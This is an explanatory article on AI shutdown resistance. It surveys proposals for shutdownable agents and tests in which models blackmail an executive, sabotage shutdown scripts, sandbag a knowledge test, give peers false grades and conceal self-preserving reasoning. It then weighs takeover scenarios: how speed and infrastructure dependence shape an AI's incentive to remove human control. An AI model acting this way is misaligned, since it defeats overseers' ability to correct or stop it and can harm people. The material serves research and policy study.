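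In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) train agents in this way by reducing their reward when they keep choosing lives of the same length. The training made four language models somewhat less willing to give something up to delay shutdown. Thorstad objects that it also makes agents less useful. In a simple game, an agent has two moves to collect coins and can press a button to get three more moves. A fully trained agent presses the button only half the time, however many coins it could collect by playing longer. If the short game offered 1 coin and the long game 99, the agent would average 50. Cullen and colleagues measure usefulness separately for each game length, so this loss doesn't affect their scores.

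Agents of this kind can also resist shutdown by accident. Thornley imagines one that builds a paperclip factory on the most convenient site, which is on top of its only shutdown button. Several ways to shut it down would make this much less likely to matter. A harder case is an agent that takes its survival as evidence of its power. Suppose it expects to make 3 paperclips if it cooperates and runs for the full time, but 10 if it resists and survives, because surviving would show that it was powerful. Resisting is worse if it shuts down early and better if it doesn't, so the basic rule doesn't determine what it will do. Thornley expects it to put very little effort into resisting, because surviving after a feeble attempt would be even stronger evidence of power.

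The proposal doesn't guarantee that the agent's helpers will accept shutdown either. Thornley replies that the easiest helper to make is an exact copy, which would be equally indifferent to how long it ran. An agent that wanted a different kind of helper would have to train one, and would have the same trouble controlling it that people have controlling AI.

### An AI that wants to be switched off

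*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) proposes building an AI whose only final goal is to be shut down. To get useful work from it, people would keep the shutdown button out of its reach and offer access in return for completed tasks. They could lock the button in a safe that only a skilled hacker could open. If the AI learned to hack, it would open the safe and switch itself off before using the skill for anything else, so its goal would work as a tripwire.

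The goal of shutting down also has an advantage over goals that seem equally modest, because an AI that has shut down can't keep acting to make sure it succeeded. An AI that wants to make at least a thousand paperclips can never be completely sure it has made them, so it may go on making and counting them indefinitely.

The main objection to an AI that wants to be shut down is that it would have a reason to manipulate or frighten people into switching it off. Soares and colleagues warned that an agent that values shutdown too highly might deliberately cause harm to get someone to press the button. Goldstein and Robinson consider this problem less serious, partly because people who noticed a threat could let the AI shut down. But an AI that expected people to give in would have a reason to threaten them, and it would see them as an obstacle because they kept it running.

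The proposal also depends on what the AI thinks shutdown is. An AI that wanted only a temporary shutdown might first set up defences to stop people from disabling it permanently while it was off. Goldstein and Robinson also consider an AI that regards every copy of itself as the same individual. Switching off one machine wouldn't satisfy it, and they warn that it might try to destroy the world to make sure no copy was left running.

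### What developers do now

Developers have started to address shutdown in how they treat old models and in the rules they write for new ones. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all models it releases publicly and those in significant internal use. The promise lasts for at least "the lifetime of Anthropic as a company", as quoted in *On model weight preservation*.

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) gives safety as one reason for the commitments. In the company's tests, some Claude models took harmful actions when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* also mentions users who value particular models, researchers who want to study them, and possible risks to the models' welfare. Anthropic has committed to "retirement interviews", in which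 it asks a model for its views on its own retirement. Claude Opus 3, retired on January 5, 2026, was the first model to go through the full process.

A promise to preserve its weights should reassure a model that cares about them, if it knows about the promise and believes it. A model that wants to finish a task also needs someone to run it again, and Anthropic has promised less about that. Its *Model deprecations* expresses only a hope of making past models publicly available again at some point. In the comments on *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation*, one reader suggested restarting old models occasionally to satisfy their wish for self-preservation. Another replied that this would have most of the costs of running them full-time and few of the benefits.

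Anthropic asks its current models to accept shutdown whether or not they have been reassured. *Claude's new constitution*, published in January 2026, tells Claude that when its aims conflict it should generally put safety first, even ahead of ethics. Safety here means not undermining appropriate human oversight, which would include a legitimate decision to shut it down. Anthropic's stated reason is that current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. The robot in the off-switch game defers because of a similar doubt, but it stops deferring once it is sure enough of its own judgement. Anthropic asks Claude to accept oversight even when Claude's own ethical judgement disagrees with it, at least during the present phase of AI development.

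Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct is more explicit. It ranks human control above finishing a task and requires models to accept shutdown, according to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, a September 2026 article in THE Journal. A model must also let a task fail if the only way to complete it is to work around the rules, so an AI told to shut down halfway through translating an archive would have to leave the translation unfinished. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and planned to use a revised version to guide model development from 2027.

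## What have tests of current AI systems shown?

Researchers test what language models do when someone tries to stop them, because written rules don't determine how a model will behave. They put a model in an invented workplace, give it a job and some tools, and let it discover that someone is about to shut it down or replace it. Some models have interfered with the shutdown. The rate of interference ranges from zero to nearly 100%, depending on the model, the instructions and the situation, so comparisons between conditions are more informative than any single figure.

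### The blackmail test

Probably the best-known experiment is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, from June 2025. As Chin (2026) describes it in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, sixteen models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other companies received an ordinary business task and access to a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the emails revealed that an executive planned to shut the model down later that day and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and several other models threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a later account of how the company changed its training, reports a blackmail rate of up to 96 percent for Claude Opus 4.

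Anthropic also tested threats to the model separately from threats to its goal. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the prospect of replacement alone was enough to produce harmful actions. A conflict between the model's goal and the company's new direction was also enough to make models leak confidential documents, even when the models themselves weren't threatened. Instructing models not to blackmail anyone or leak information made both less common but didn't eliminate them.

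The researchers had deliberately removed the less harmful options, and Anthropic had seen nothing similar in real use. A member of its alignment-science team, whom Willison (2026) quotes, said the exercise was meant to give policymakers results "visceral enough to land with people". The results can still show that a model is capable of blackmail, but not how often it would happen in an ordinary office, because the scenario was built to leave blackmail as the obvious move.

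### Palisade's shutdown tests

Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI, ran a simpler test that didn't involve blackmail. Models had to solve a series of maths problems, and partway through, a message warned that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Chin reports that in the first trials, in May 2025, OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when it wasn't told to allow it, and in 7 of 100 when it was. Claude and Gemini models almost always allowed the shutdown. Palisade later saw some resistance to shutdown from a robot too.

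The full study, *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs* (Schlatter and two colleagues, 2026), covers 13 models. Thorstad reports that o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs when they were not told to allow it. When they were told to allow it, o3 resisted in 2 percent of runs and GPT-5 in none, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72 percent. Grok 4's rate was 67 percent when the instruction added that it applied even if the task was unfinished, and 2 percent when the instruction put shutdown above all other instructions.

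*Existential Indifference* (2026), a paper about training AI systems not to value their own survival, reports higher figures for Palisade's work, with more than 100,000 trials and resistance rates of up to 97 percent despite explicit instructions not to interfere. Part of the gap may come from where the researchers put those instructions, since Zhang and colleagues note that placement also changed how often models interfered.

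A few words may make so much difference because the instructions conflict. A model told to solve every problem and also to allow a shutdown that prevents this may give priority to the wrong instruction. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined this possibility in Palisade's test. The company's interpretability team concluded from Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning that the model was trying to finish what it treated as its main goal. The resistance disappeared once the prompt made clear that allowing shutdown came first.

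Thorstad recounts that the same team tried further clarifications on three leading models. In one, the team told the models how to comply, which was just to keep asking for the next problem. In another, it told them they were being shut down so that they could be wiped and replaced with a more capable system. Each clarification eliminated the resistance. The second result is hard to reconcile with a wish to survive, because a model that wanted to survive should have resisted more once told it would be wiped.

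In one variation of Palisade's tests, telling models that they would never run again modestly increased interference with shutdown among those that already interfered. This could be a sign that the models wanted to keep running. They could also have been trying to finish their maths problems, which they could do later only if they ran again. The result doesn't show which explanation is right, because the message made shutdown worse for both the model and its task.

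Other tests varied how strongly the prompt stressed the goal. In December 2024, Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, gave OpenAI's o1 a strongly worded goal and let it find signs that it would be replaced. The model tried to disable its monitoring in about 5 percent of these tests, compared with less than 1 percent of tests without the strong wording. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes a similar pattern that Google DeepMind reported in March 2026. Scheming and sabotage for self-preservation fell to almost nothing when prompts didn't stress the importance of the goal, and the team noted that businesses almost never stress goals this way in their prompts.

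### Requests to stop during ordinary work

If unfinished tasks cause much of the resistance, it should also appear in everyday work, where there is always something left to do. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted a request to stop into recordings of AI agents doing software tasks and of real developers working with AI, then observed what a model did next. They ran 63,000 tests on seven models. Each model could check a digital signature to see whether the request came from its real operator.

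Models failed to comply in 0.8 percent of tests on one set of software tasks, 3.6 percent on another and 1.4 percent on the developers' sessions. The highest failure rate was 11.7 percent, for Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B on the second set. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 did not exceed 0.3 percent on any of the three.

In an earlier version without the signature check, Fable 5's rate on the second set was 23 percent, and Qwen's was 47.5 percent. An agent has some reason to doubt such requests, because a line of text telling it to stop could come from an attacker. Biyani and colleagues also hid false stop requests in files that the agents had to read. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which nearly always obeyed real requests, stopped for 26 of 32 false ones, while Fable 5 stopped for one. Some of the resistance recorded in shutdown tests is therefore sensible suspicion, and a model that lets anyone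 switch it off could get a perfect score.

Some agents checked the signature, learned that the request was genuine and still carried on, so suspicion can't explain every case. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, put off one confirmed shutdown because it had finished a repair but hadn't submitted it. In another case, when told that it had nearly used up its budget and must stop, it treated this as a reason to hurry. Across the three sets, agents put the task first in between 12 and 26 percent of non-compliant responses, and in others they pointed out that the work was nearly done. The model's own survival was not among the main categories of stated reasons. About a fifth of the failures in the developers' sessions barely counted as failures, because the agent agreed to stop but chose the action for postponing.

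Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, tested the role of the task more directly. Their agents did seven kinds of routine computer work, each with an approved method and a tempting shortcut, such as keeping a machine running past its shutdown or taking another team's budget. Ten models took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1 percent), and two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of those cases.

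Each task came in eight versions. When the approved method worked, agents took the forbidden shortcut in 4 of 210 runs. When the researchers blocked that method, leaving the shortcut as the only way to finish the task, agents took it in 37 of 210. Adding a threat to the agent's existence lowered the rate by only half a percentage point. When the rules allowed the shortcut but it no longer helped with the task, agents used it much less than when it was both allowed and useful. These results fit agents that care about finishing the task much better than agents that care about continuing to run.

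### Protecting itself or something else

The strongest evidence for a preference for continuing to run comes from Zhang and colleagues, who tested 15 models in November 2026. In their tests, a simulated person gives an agent a decision to make about itself, such as whether to shut down, accept closer monitoring or report its own mistake. The agent learns from its tools what it will lose by making the right decision, and the person then stays silent. The researchers assess the agent's behaviour using a second AI model as a judge and fixed rules applied to the record of its actions.

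Agents protected themselves in 26.4 percent of 6,944 runs. The rate was 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 64 percent for its Gemini 3.1 Pro. These rates are much higher than in ordinary work, partly because the scenarios combine several pressures and partly because the definition of self-protection is broad enough to include protesting before complying. Claude Haiku 5.5 had a rate of 61 percent, but it mostly stalled, and in 43 percent of its cases it handed the decision back to the person, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge can be reasonable. Gemini 3.1 Pro acted covertly in more than half of its cases.

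To separate the possible motives, the researchers changed one feature of a scenario at a time. Replacing permanent deletion with a restricted mode halved the share of runs in which an agent protected itself and the right outcome did not happen, from 24 to 12 percent. Cases in which the agent mentioned its own fate fell from 10 to 3 percent of all runs, while those in which it mentioned the task stayed at 12 percent. Ensuring that someone else would cover the work halved the cases in which the agent mentioned the task, but left those in which it mentioned its own fate unchanged. Both motives, or at least both patterns of behaviour, seem to exist, and different changes to the scenario reduce them.

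Zhang and colleagues also built pairs of scenarios in which the agent makes the same decision but the cost falls somewhere else:

| What the agent must do | First version | Second version | Failure rate in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take a knowledge test | A high score leads to its replacement and deletion | The score changes nothing | 24% and 5% |
| Label conversations to train a deception detector | The detector will monitor the agent | It will monitor another AI or a human employee | 21% and 7% |
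| Uninstall itself and delete its memory | The memory holds the only copy of a free clinic's notes | It holds no such notes | 54% and 10% |
| Mark which services survive a cost cut | The rule removes an ordinary tool | The rule removes the agent | 64% and 51% |

The knowledge test is the hardest result to explain by devotion to a task. The task was to answer the questions, and agents deliberately got them wrong much more often when a good score would end in their deletion. The last two pairs count against a simple survival instinct. Agents resisted their own deletion far more often when a clinic's notes would be lost with them, although telling someone about the notes would have been enough, and they protected an ordinary tool at least as readily as themselves. (The difference in the last pair could be due to chance.)

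*Existential Indifference* describes a separate test in which a model decides whether a newer system should replace an older one. Some models invented switching costs when playing the older system and dismissed the same costs when playing the newer one. Zhang and colleagues add that this bias was greatest when the newer system was only slightly better. So a model may accept a clearly better successor but still favour itself when the choice is close.

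What an agent tells people can be a poor guide to whether it is acting to preserve itself. In 35 percent of the cases of self-preservation, the agent promised to take the required step and never did. One of OpenAI's models, gpt-oss-120b, reasoned mainly about its own survival in 35 of its 79 cases but told the person so in only 17 of them, so a tester reading only the conversation would have missed the rest.

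### Models that protect other models

Models also interfere with the shutdown of other AIs. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), a team led by the Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song asked models to grade another AI's work or manage the files containing its weights. Doing the job properly would lead to the other AI's shutdown. All eight models sometimes protected the other AI, for example by giving it false scores or interfering with the shutdown. Kahn reports that Gemini 3 Flash interfered with the shutdown in 99.7 percent of trials when it had a record of working well with the other AI. Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused to take part and argued that the other AI deserved an appeal.

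Neither an assigned goal nor vague instructions can easily explain this. Song told Kahn that her prompts didn't stress the goal, and a model that inflates a score is doing its assigned job badly. Models also protected themselves more when another AI was involved. Gemini 3 Pro interfered with its own shutdown 31 percent of the time when it had information about a peer, and 1 percent otherwise. Gemini 3 Flash's reasoning included the concern that its peer would lose a partner if it were shut down.

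The researchers suggested two possible causes to Fortune (2026): a general reluctance to harm other agents, or "something resembling AI solidarity". The difference matters because AIs that side with each other might also side against people. *Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication on five models, tested these explanations by replacing the AI colleague with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. The four models in this comparison showed no significant difference between protecting the person and protecting the AI, which favours the first explanation. They seem to have been reluctant to hurt a colleague of either kind, even though their instructions required an honest grade.

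The replication confirmed that models protect trusted colleagues more than uncooperative ones, but some of its rates differed from the original study's by over 20 percentage points. It also found that the behaviour didn't grow with capability within the Qwen3.5 family, where larger models generally protected their peers less than smaller ones did.

### Imitation of stories, and what training changed

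A language model that faces deletion and has a compromising secret in its inbox may resort to blackmail because it was trained on many stories in which an AI refuses to die. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) reach roughly this conclusion about Claude 4. They considered whether Anthropic's training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, but found a gap in the safety training more likely. Nearly all of that training consisted of conversations without tools. On this account, when the model met a situation the training didn't cover, it fell back on what it had learned from its initial training text about how AI characters behave.

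Their first piece of evidence is that in a related test, about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. They also trained a model on new stories about AIs that behaved well, none of them about blackmail, and the model then misbehaved less. In a larger version of this experiment that added documents about Claude's constitution, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent.

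These experiments show that fiction can change how a model behaves under threat. They don't prove that fiction caused the original blackmail, because good examples might also correct a fault with another cause. Even if the model were imitating a fictional villain, the blackmail could do harm, because the email would still reach the person it threatens.

In *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026), Amanda Gefter argues that stories about machines with a will to survive reveal more about us than about language models. She opens with the historian Yuval Noah Harari's account of how GPT-4 tricked a human worker into solving a visual puzzle for it, and calls that account "wildly misleading". Her criticism also applies to reports of the blackmail test that don't mention the lack of alternatives. It applies less to the knowledge test in the table above, where the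 researchers changed only the consequences of a high score and the agents' answers changed with them.

Kutasov and colleagues also tried to fix this by training the model on situations like the test. About 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave reduced misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also explained the AI's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 percent. Training on conversations in which a human had the dilemma and the AI gave advice matched the best training on test-like situations with about a twenty-eighth of the text, and it improved the model's behaviour more widely.

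Anthropic reported in May 2026 that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail completely in this test. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved this by training on similar scenarios, and it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which learned from the broader material. A later set of case studies from Anthropic describes models from several developers sabotaging code, helping with fraud and falsifying labels used to monitor AI. Claude Haiku 5.5's 61 percent in November suggests that a model can stop using blackmail and still be slow to accept a decision against itself. However, Claude Opus 5.5 had one of the lowest rates in the same test and never acted covertly.

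### When models suspect a test

All these rates could be misleading if models can tell that the situation isn't real. In the blackmail test, Claude Opus 4 sometimes stated whether it thought it was being tested. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 percent of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those in which it said it was a test. Models may behave well when they suspect someone is watching, which would make tests underestimate the danger.

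The comparison is weaker than it looks because the experiment didn't control what the model believed. Runs in which it called the situation real may have differed in other ways, and a model already inclined to blackmail might be more likely to describe the threat as real. When Zhang and colleagues told agents outright that they were in an evaluation, self-preservation fell only from 68 to 60 percent. In their main tests, Kimi K3 wrote in its reasoning that the situation was probably a test in 95 percent of the runs they examined, yet it protected itself in 29 percent. Suspecting a test could even raise the rate in some models, if they treat an obvious test as fiction in which they have a role.

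Realistic tests reduce the problem. Biyani and colleagues asked two other AI models to judge how much each recording looked like an evaluation. The developers' sessions, even with the shutdown request added, scored about the same as genuine use, while the standard software tasks were easy to recognise. If models were hiding resistance when they recognised a test, they should have resisted more often in the developers' sessions. Their resistance rate there was 1.4 percent, between the rates for the two recognisable sets. The sets also differed in tools and scoring, so this result is only modestly reassuring.

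### One executive or people in general?

In the blackmail test, the model threatened to harm an executive to stop him from shutting it down, which is hostility in the sense used here. Kutasov and colleagues publish a sample of the model's reasoning, which starts from its assigned goal of serving American interests. The sample then states that being decommissioned would end the model's ability to do so, and identifies the executive's affair as the most effective leverage. It contains no view about people as a group. The model went through all four steps from an off switch to an attack, but against one person and in a situation where the researchers had closed off the better alternatives.

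None of the other experiments found a model that judged people in general to be a threat either. The models in Palisade's tests interfered with a shutdown without acting against anyone. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, 19 percent of the self-preserving agents gave other people as their reason, and Kimi K3 reasoned mostly about the users who depended on it. The agents in the replication protected a human colleague about as much as an AI colleague, which they would have had little reason to do if they regarded people as enemies.

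But these experiments could hardly have found such a judgement, because they weren't designed to detect one. Each presents a single decision about one AI, usually due to take effect almost immediately. A better test would continue after the threat had ended. Suppose the executive in the blackmail test resigns and his successor cancels the shutdown. If the model went on to collect compromising material about the successor, who had done nothing to threaten it, that would suggest it saw people in that position as a threat. If it did the same to employees with no power over it, that would suggest a broader belief about people.

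Gradual, preventive behaviour of this kind is mostly untested. Biyani and colleagues note that an agent would get a perfect score in their tests if it manipulated its operator into never requesting a shutdown. They also tested only goals given in the agents' instructions, so the results provide little evidence about any goals a model might have picked up in training. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of systems released up to mid-2025 and rated the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible". The rating describes the quality of the evidence, which came from few studies and narrow settings, rather than the size of the danger.

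## What difference do great speed and dependence on other people's machines make?

The models in those tests had little time to plan, and none could have replaced the people who kept its servers running. A much faster AI would have time to plan, but it would still need electricity and working chips, which people supply for now.

### A thousand times human speed

In the 2011 theory papers, the computer is infinitely fast, so thinking takes no time. A real machine thinks only a finite number of times faster than a human (its speed-up factor), and the world keeps changing while it thinks.

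Bostrom uses the term "speed superintelligence" for a system that can do everything a human mind can do, only much faster. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes examples from his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A mind running 10,000 times as fast as a brain could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A falling teacup would seem to it to take several hours to land. (A fall from table height would seem to last about an hour.) At a million times human speed, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

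If an AI thinks 1,000 times as fast as a person, one day of human deliberation gives it about 2.7 subjective years, where a subjective year is the amount of thinking a person does in a year. If its operators decide at five on Friday afternoon to review it at nine on Monday morning, it has over seven subjective years to prepare.

The same arithmetic makes people look less dangerous. If the chance that they will shut the agent down is 1 percent per calendar year, it is only about 0.001 percent per subjective year and 0.1 percent per subjective century.

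How much speed helps the agent depends on what it wants. Suppose it wants to prove a theorem that needs 50 years of thought at human speed. At that speed, the chance that someone shuts it down before it finishes is about 40 percent. At 1,000 times human speed, it finishes in 18 days and the risk is 0.05 percent. But if it wants to look after an oak wood for 50 years, the risk is about 40 percent however fast it thinks.

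Speed also takes hardware. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, a post about emulated brains, assumes that running a mind twice as fast takes about twice the computing power. A thousandfold speed-up would therefore take about as much computing power as running a thousand copies at human speed. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload will fall at least fourfold a year if recent trends hold. At a fourfold fall each year, in about five years a thousand units of computing would cost what one unit costs now.

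More computing power doesn't always make one mind faster, though. Sandberg (2018), in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, distinguishes work that many processors can share, such as adding up a long list of numbers, from work in which each step depends on the one before. A thousand copies of an AI could read a thousand reports in a day, but they might not finish a long chain of reasoning any sooner than one copy.

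### Does the agent count by the calendar or by its thoughts?

Whether speed makes the threat of shutdown matter less depends on how the agent values the future. Suppose it gets a steady benefit for as long as it runs, and a discount rate δ sets how quickly later benefits lose value. Let *h* be the yearly chance of shutdown and *s* the speed-up factor. The share of its future's value that the agent expects to lose to shutdown is roughly

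$$\text{by the calendar: }\frac{h}{h+\delta}\qquad\qquad\text{by its thoughts: }\frac{h}{h+s\,\delta}$$

δ applies to each calendar year in the calendar version and to each subjective year in the other. The agent experiences *s* subjective years per calendar year.

An agent that faces a 1 percent chance of shutdown each calendar year and discounts its future by 5 percent per calendar year loses about 17 percent of its future's value to that risk, however fast it thinks. If it thinks 1,000 times as fast as a human and instead discounts by 5 percent for each human year's worth of thinking, it loses about 0.02 percent.

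These shares are also the highest risk of destruction that each agent would accept in a plan to end the danger permanently. The calendar agent would accept a plan with a 15 percent chance of destroying it. The other agent would reject a plan with even a 1 in 1,000 chance, because shutdown is too far away by its own clock to justify that risk.

An agent that wants something to happen in the world, such as parcels arriving by Friday, has a reason to measure time by the calendar. One that wants as much reward as possible from each step of its own activity might measure time in steps. Ring and Orseau's agents also count steps, but they take turns with the environment, so infinite speed doesn't increase the number of steps before a danger arrives.

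How steps are counted also matters in a model by Saklakov, summarised in *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy* (Potapov, 2026). An agent under human control faces a fixed chance of shutdown at each step. It can remove that chance by confronting people, which carries a one-time penalty. A discount factor sets how much weight the agent gives to later steps. Far-sighted agents can have strong reasons to remove the threat of shutdown.

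How far ahead an agent looks in clock time depends on how long each step lasts. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent looks about 100 steps ahead, which is about four days if each step takes an hour. If engineers make the agent 1,000 times faster and leave the discount factor alone, it looks only about six minutes ahead. It then has almost no reason to worry about operators who will take a day to decide whether to shut it down, though it could still resist one who was about to do so.

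Sandberg expects fast change to bring more uncertainty, which would lead a fast decision-maker to discount the future more steeply and treat projects such as settling other planets as too distant to plan for. This is a tendency that an agent with a fixed long-term goal need not share. Nobody writes a discount rate into a language model's goals, so it is hard to predict whether a much faster successor would measure delays in calendar time or in its own faster time.

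### Time to find a peaceful way out

A fast agent has more time to look for ways to stay running without hurting anyone. The robot with the noisy fan did best by explaining the noise, but it first had to think of doing that. With seven subjective years between Friday and Monday, an agent could check its own work for whatever worried its operators, prepare evidence that it was safe, and draft hundreds of possible agreements.

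Operators would still have to read a fast agent's proposals, and Sandberg points out that the slowest participant sets the pace of an interaction. If an operator takes an hour to read a proposal, the agent waits nearly six subjective weeks for an answer. Sandberg thinks such delays could encourage fast systems to deal mostly with each other and limit their contact with people.

Plans that need people's agreement go at human speed, while an agent that can copy its weights to another computer without asking doesn't have to wait for anyone. Speed gives the agent more options of both kinds, but it makes the cooperative ones slow in comparison. This matters most to an agent that measures time by how much it thinks, since one that goes by the clock loses little by waiting an hour.

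People can also prepare responses in advance. Sandberg's example is the circuit breaker that automatically halts trading on a stock exchange. An automatic off switch that reacted in a hundredth of a second would leave the agent only ten subjective seconds. But Sandberg warns that a circuit breaker can create a false sense of security, because it stops only the events its designers described.

The agent's speed could also make people more likely to shut it down. In Saklakov's model, people who expect an AI to gain from confrontation have a reason to stop it first, which gives the AI more reason to avoid being stopped. Operators who know they can't react in time have to act early. A 1 percent yearly chance of shutdown might be realistic for a slow system but much too low for one that could outthink its operators over a weekend. If the operators' worry raised that chance to 20 percent, the calendar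 agent would expect to lose about 80 percent of its future's value instead of 17 percent.

### What speed does not shorten

A fast mind still has to wait for information. A camera that takes 60 pictures a second would give an agent running at 1,000 times human speed a new picture about every 17 subjective seconds. A faster camera would collect less light for each picture. Sandberg writes that "to fast sensors, the world is dim and noisy". The agent would also have to wait for its actions, since a robot arm that takes two seconds to reach a switch would take over half an hour of subjective time.

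Distance also becomes a problem. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 70 percent of the speed of light, so a message from London to New York and back would take about a minute of the agent's subjective time. An agent whose parts have to exchange results constantly would need to keep them close together. It could store backups on other continents, but the fast mind would probably be in one place, where people could find it and cut its power.

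Under Amdahl's law, speeding up one part of a job can't save more time than that part takes. Suppose designing and producing a better chip takes nine years of thinking and one year of building and testing. At 1,000 times human speed, the thinking takes about three days, so the whole job takes just over a year. Raising the speed-up to a million would save only another three days.

In *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, Gwern considers a room that gives a person extra time to think. He finds surprisingly few uses for it, partly because of Amdahl's law and partly because the person inside faces severe penalties. An AI could avoid or reduce most of those penalties, so he expects it to use a speed-up quite effectively. It could also plan its experiments better and need fewer of them. But if each trial of a manufacturing process took three months and depended on the result of the last,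 twenty trials would still take five years.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates how fast physical production could grow if AI could do all the cognitive work that people do. He uses US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. With 2017 production methods and no new technology, a fully automated economy could double its output in about a year, or in well under two years with construction delays included.

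The start would be slower, because most of the robots and automated factories don't exist yet. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double and another two to double again. That growth would be extraordinarily fast by historical standards, but an agent running at 1,000 times human speed would wait 4,000 subjective years for the first doubling.

### Who keeps the machines running?

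In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, Tegmark (2014) argues that an AI that wants better hardware will also want to survive, since being shut down would be "the ultimate hardware degradation". By the same logic, the AI has reason to protect whoever repairs its hardware, which for an AI in a data centre means a great many people.

| What the AI needs | Who provides it now | What happens if they stop |
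|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Power-station staff, fuel suppliers and line crews | The machines stop once backup batteries and fuel run out |
| Cooling | Technicians who maintain pumps, fans and chillers | The machines overheat and switch themselves off |
| Repairs | Engineers and outside service companies | The number of working machines falls month by month |
| New chips | Specialist companies in several countries | The AI can't replace chips as they wear out |

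Some data centres have started to generate their own electricity. Krugman describes in *What Happens If AI Hits An Energy Wall?* how Elon Musk installed gas turbines at his data centre in Memphis because the grid had no power to spare. The turbines make the site less dependent on the grid, but they still need gas and people to service them.

The chips need regular attention as well. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers 855 days of records from a University of Illinois system with 1,168 GPUs, the chips that run most AI models. Each GPU machine was available 99.5 percent of the time, or about seven minutes of downtime a day. After one error, a machine took 23 hours to return to service. Another error lasted 17 days because no monitoring was in place to prompt a reset.

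Software can do part of this work. *SIGMA* (2025) describes training jobs on about 2,000 AI chips, where operators automated much of the recovery from faults. Between March and August 2025, the average time to return a faulty machine to service fell from about 56 hours to 5. These figures assume that a replacement was always available immediately. In practice, repair times depended mostly on when an outside company could service the chips, and an AI wouldn't shorten that wait by thinking faster.

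### How long would a data centre run with nobody there?

Microsoft tested an unattended data centre by sealing servers in a capsule and leaving it on the seabed off Orkney for two years from June 2018. TechRadar reports that 8 of the 855 servers failed, one-eighth of the usual rate on land. The project's leader thought this was partly because nobody was on board to disturb the equipment. Microsoft hoped later versions could run unattended for perhaps ten years.

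But the capsule's electricity came from the Orkney grid, which people ran throughout. The servers also weren't modern AI hardware, which seems to fail much more often. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that hardware in IBM's AI systems failed at a rate of 2 to 5 percent a month, and that many failures needed repair by the vendor.

If failures continued at IBM's rates and nobody repaired anything, half the machines would be lost in almost three years at 2 percent a month, or in just over one year at 5 percent. An AI that could manage with a tenth of the machines would have roughly four to nine years. These estimates are rough, because some failures need only a restart, while wear would make others more common as the chips aged.

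AI Impacts argues in a post that an AI which killed everyone in a world like today's would also destroy itself, because people run the power stations and make the replacement parts. The post estimates that GPUs last about five to seven years. The electricity would probably fail much sooner. The post also points out that much of the knowledge needed to make new GPUs exists only in engineers' heads. An AI might be able to learn all this, but it would be risking its survival on skills it had never tested. If it secretly built a chip factory to test them first, people would be much more likely to notice than if it had only kept its intentions secret.

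A commenter on the post objected that it doesn't try to solve these problems from the AI's side and so overlooks obvious partial solutions. The objection seems fair, since an AI could stockpile fuel, run its chips gently, take spares from idle data centres, and use one robot to repair another. These measures would give it more time to learn how to make chips, but it would need robots and a reliable power supply before it lost the people.

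The suicide argument also assumes that the agent cares about what happens years from now. AI Impacts acknowledges this and adds that an AI without long-term goals would have less reason to kill everyone. A very fast agent could fall between these cases. If it thinks 1,000 times as fast as a human and discounts by 5 percent per subjective year, anything more than about seven weeks away counts for less than a thousandth of its full value. It would therefore hardly care about its chips eventually wearing out. But it would still lose about 38 percent of its future's value if the power failed one week from now, so it would have a reason to protect the power-station staff but almost none to protect the chip-makers.

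### How robots change the estimates

Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter edited by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, defines a self-sufficient AI population as one that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Such a population would need the whole chain of production, from mines and power stations to chip factories, and robots to maintain it. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND lists the ability to carry on without human support among four things an AI would need to wipe people out.

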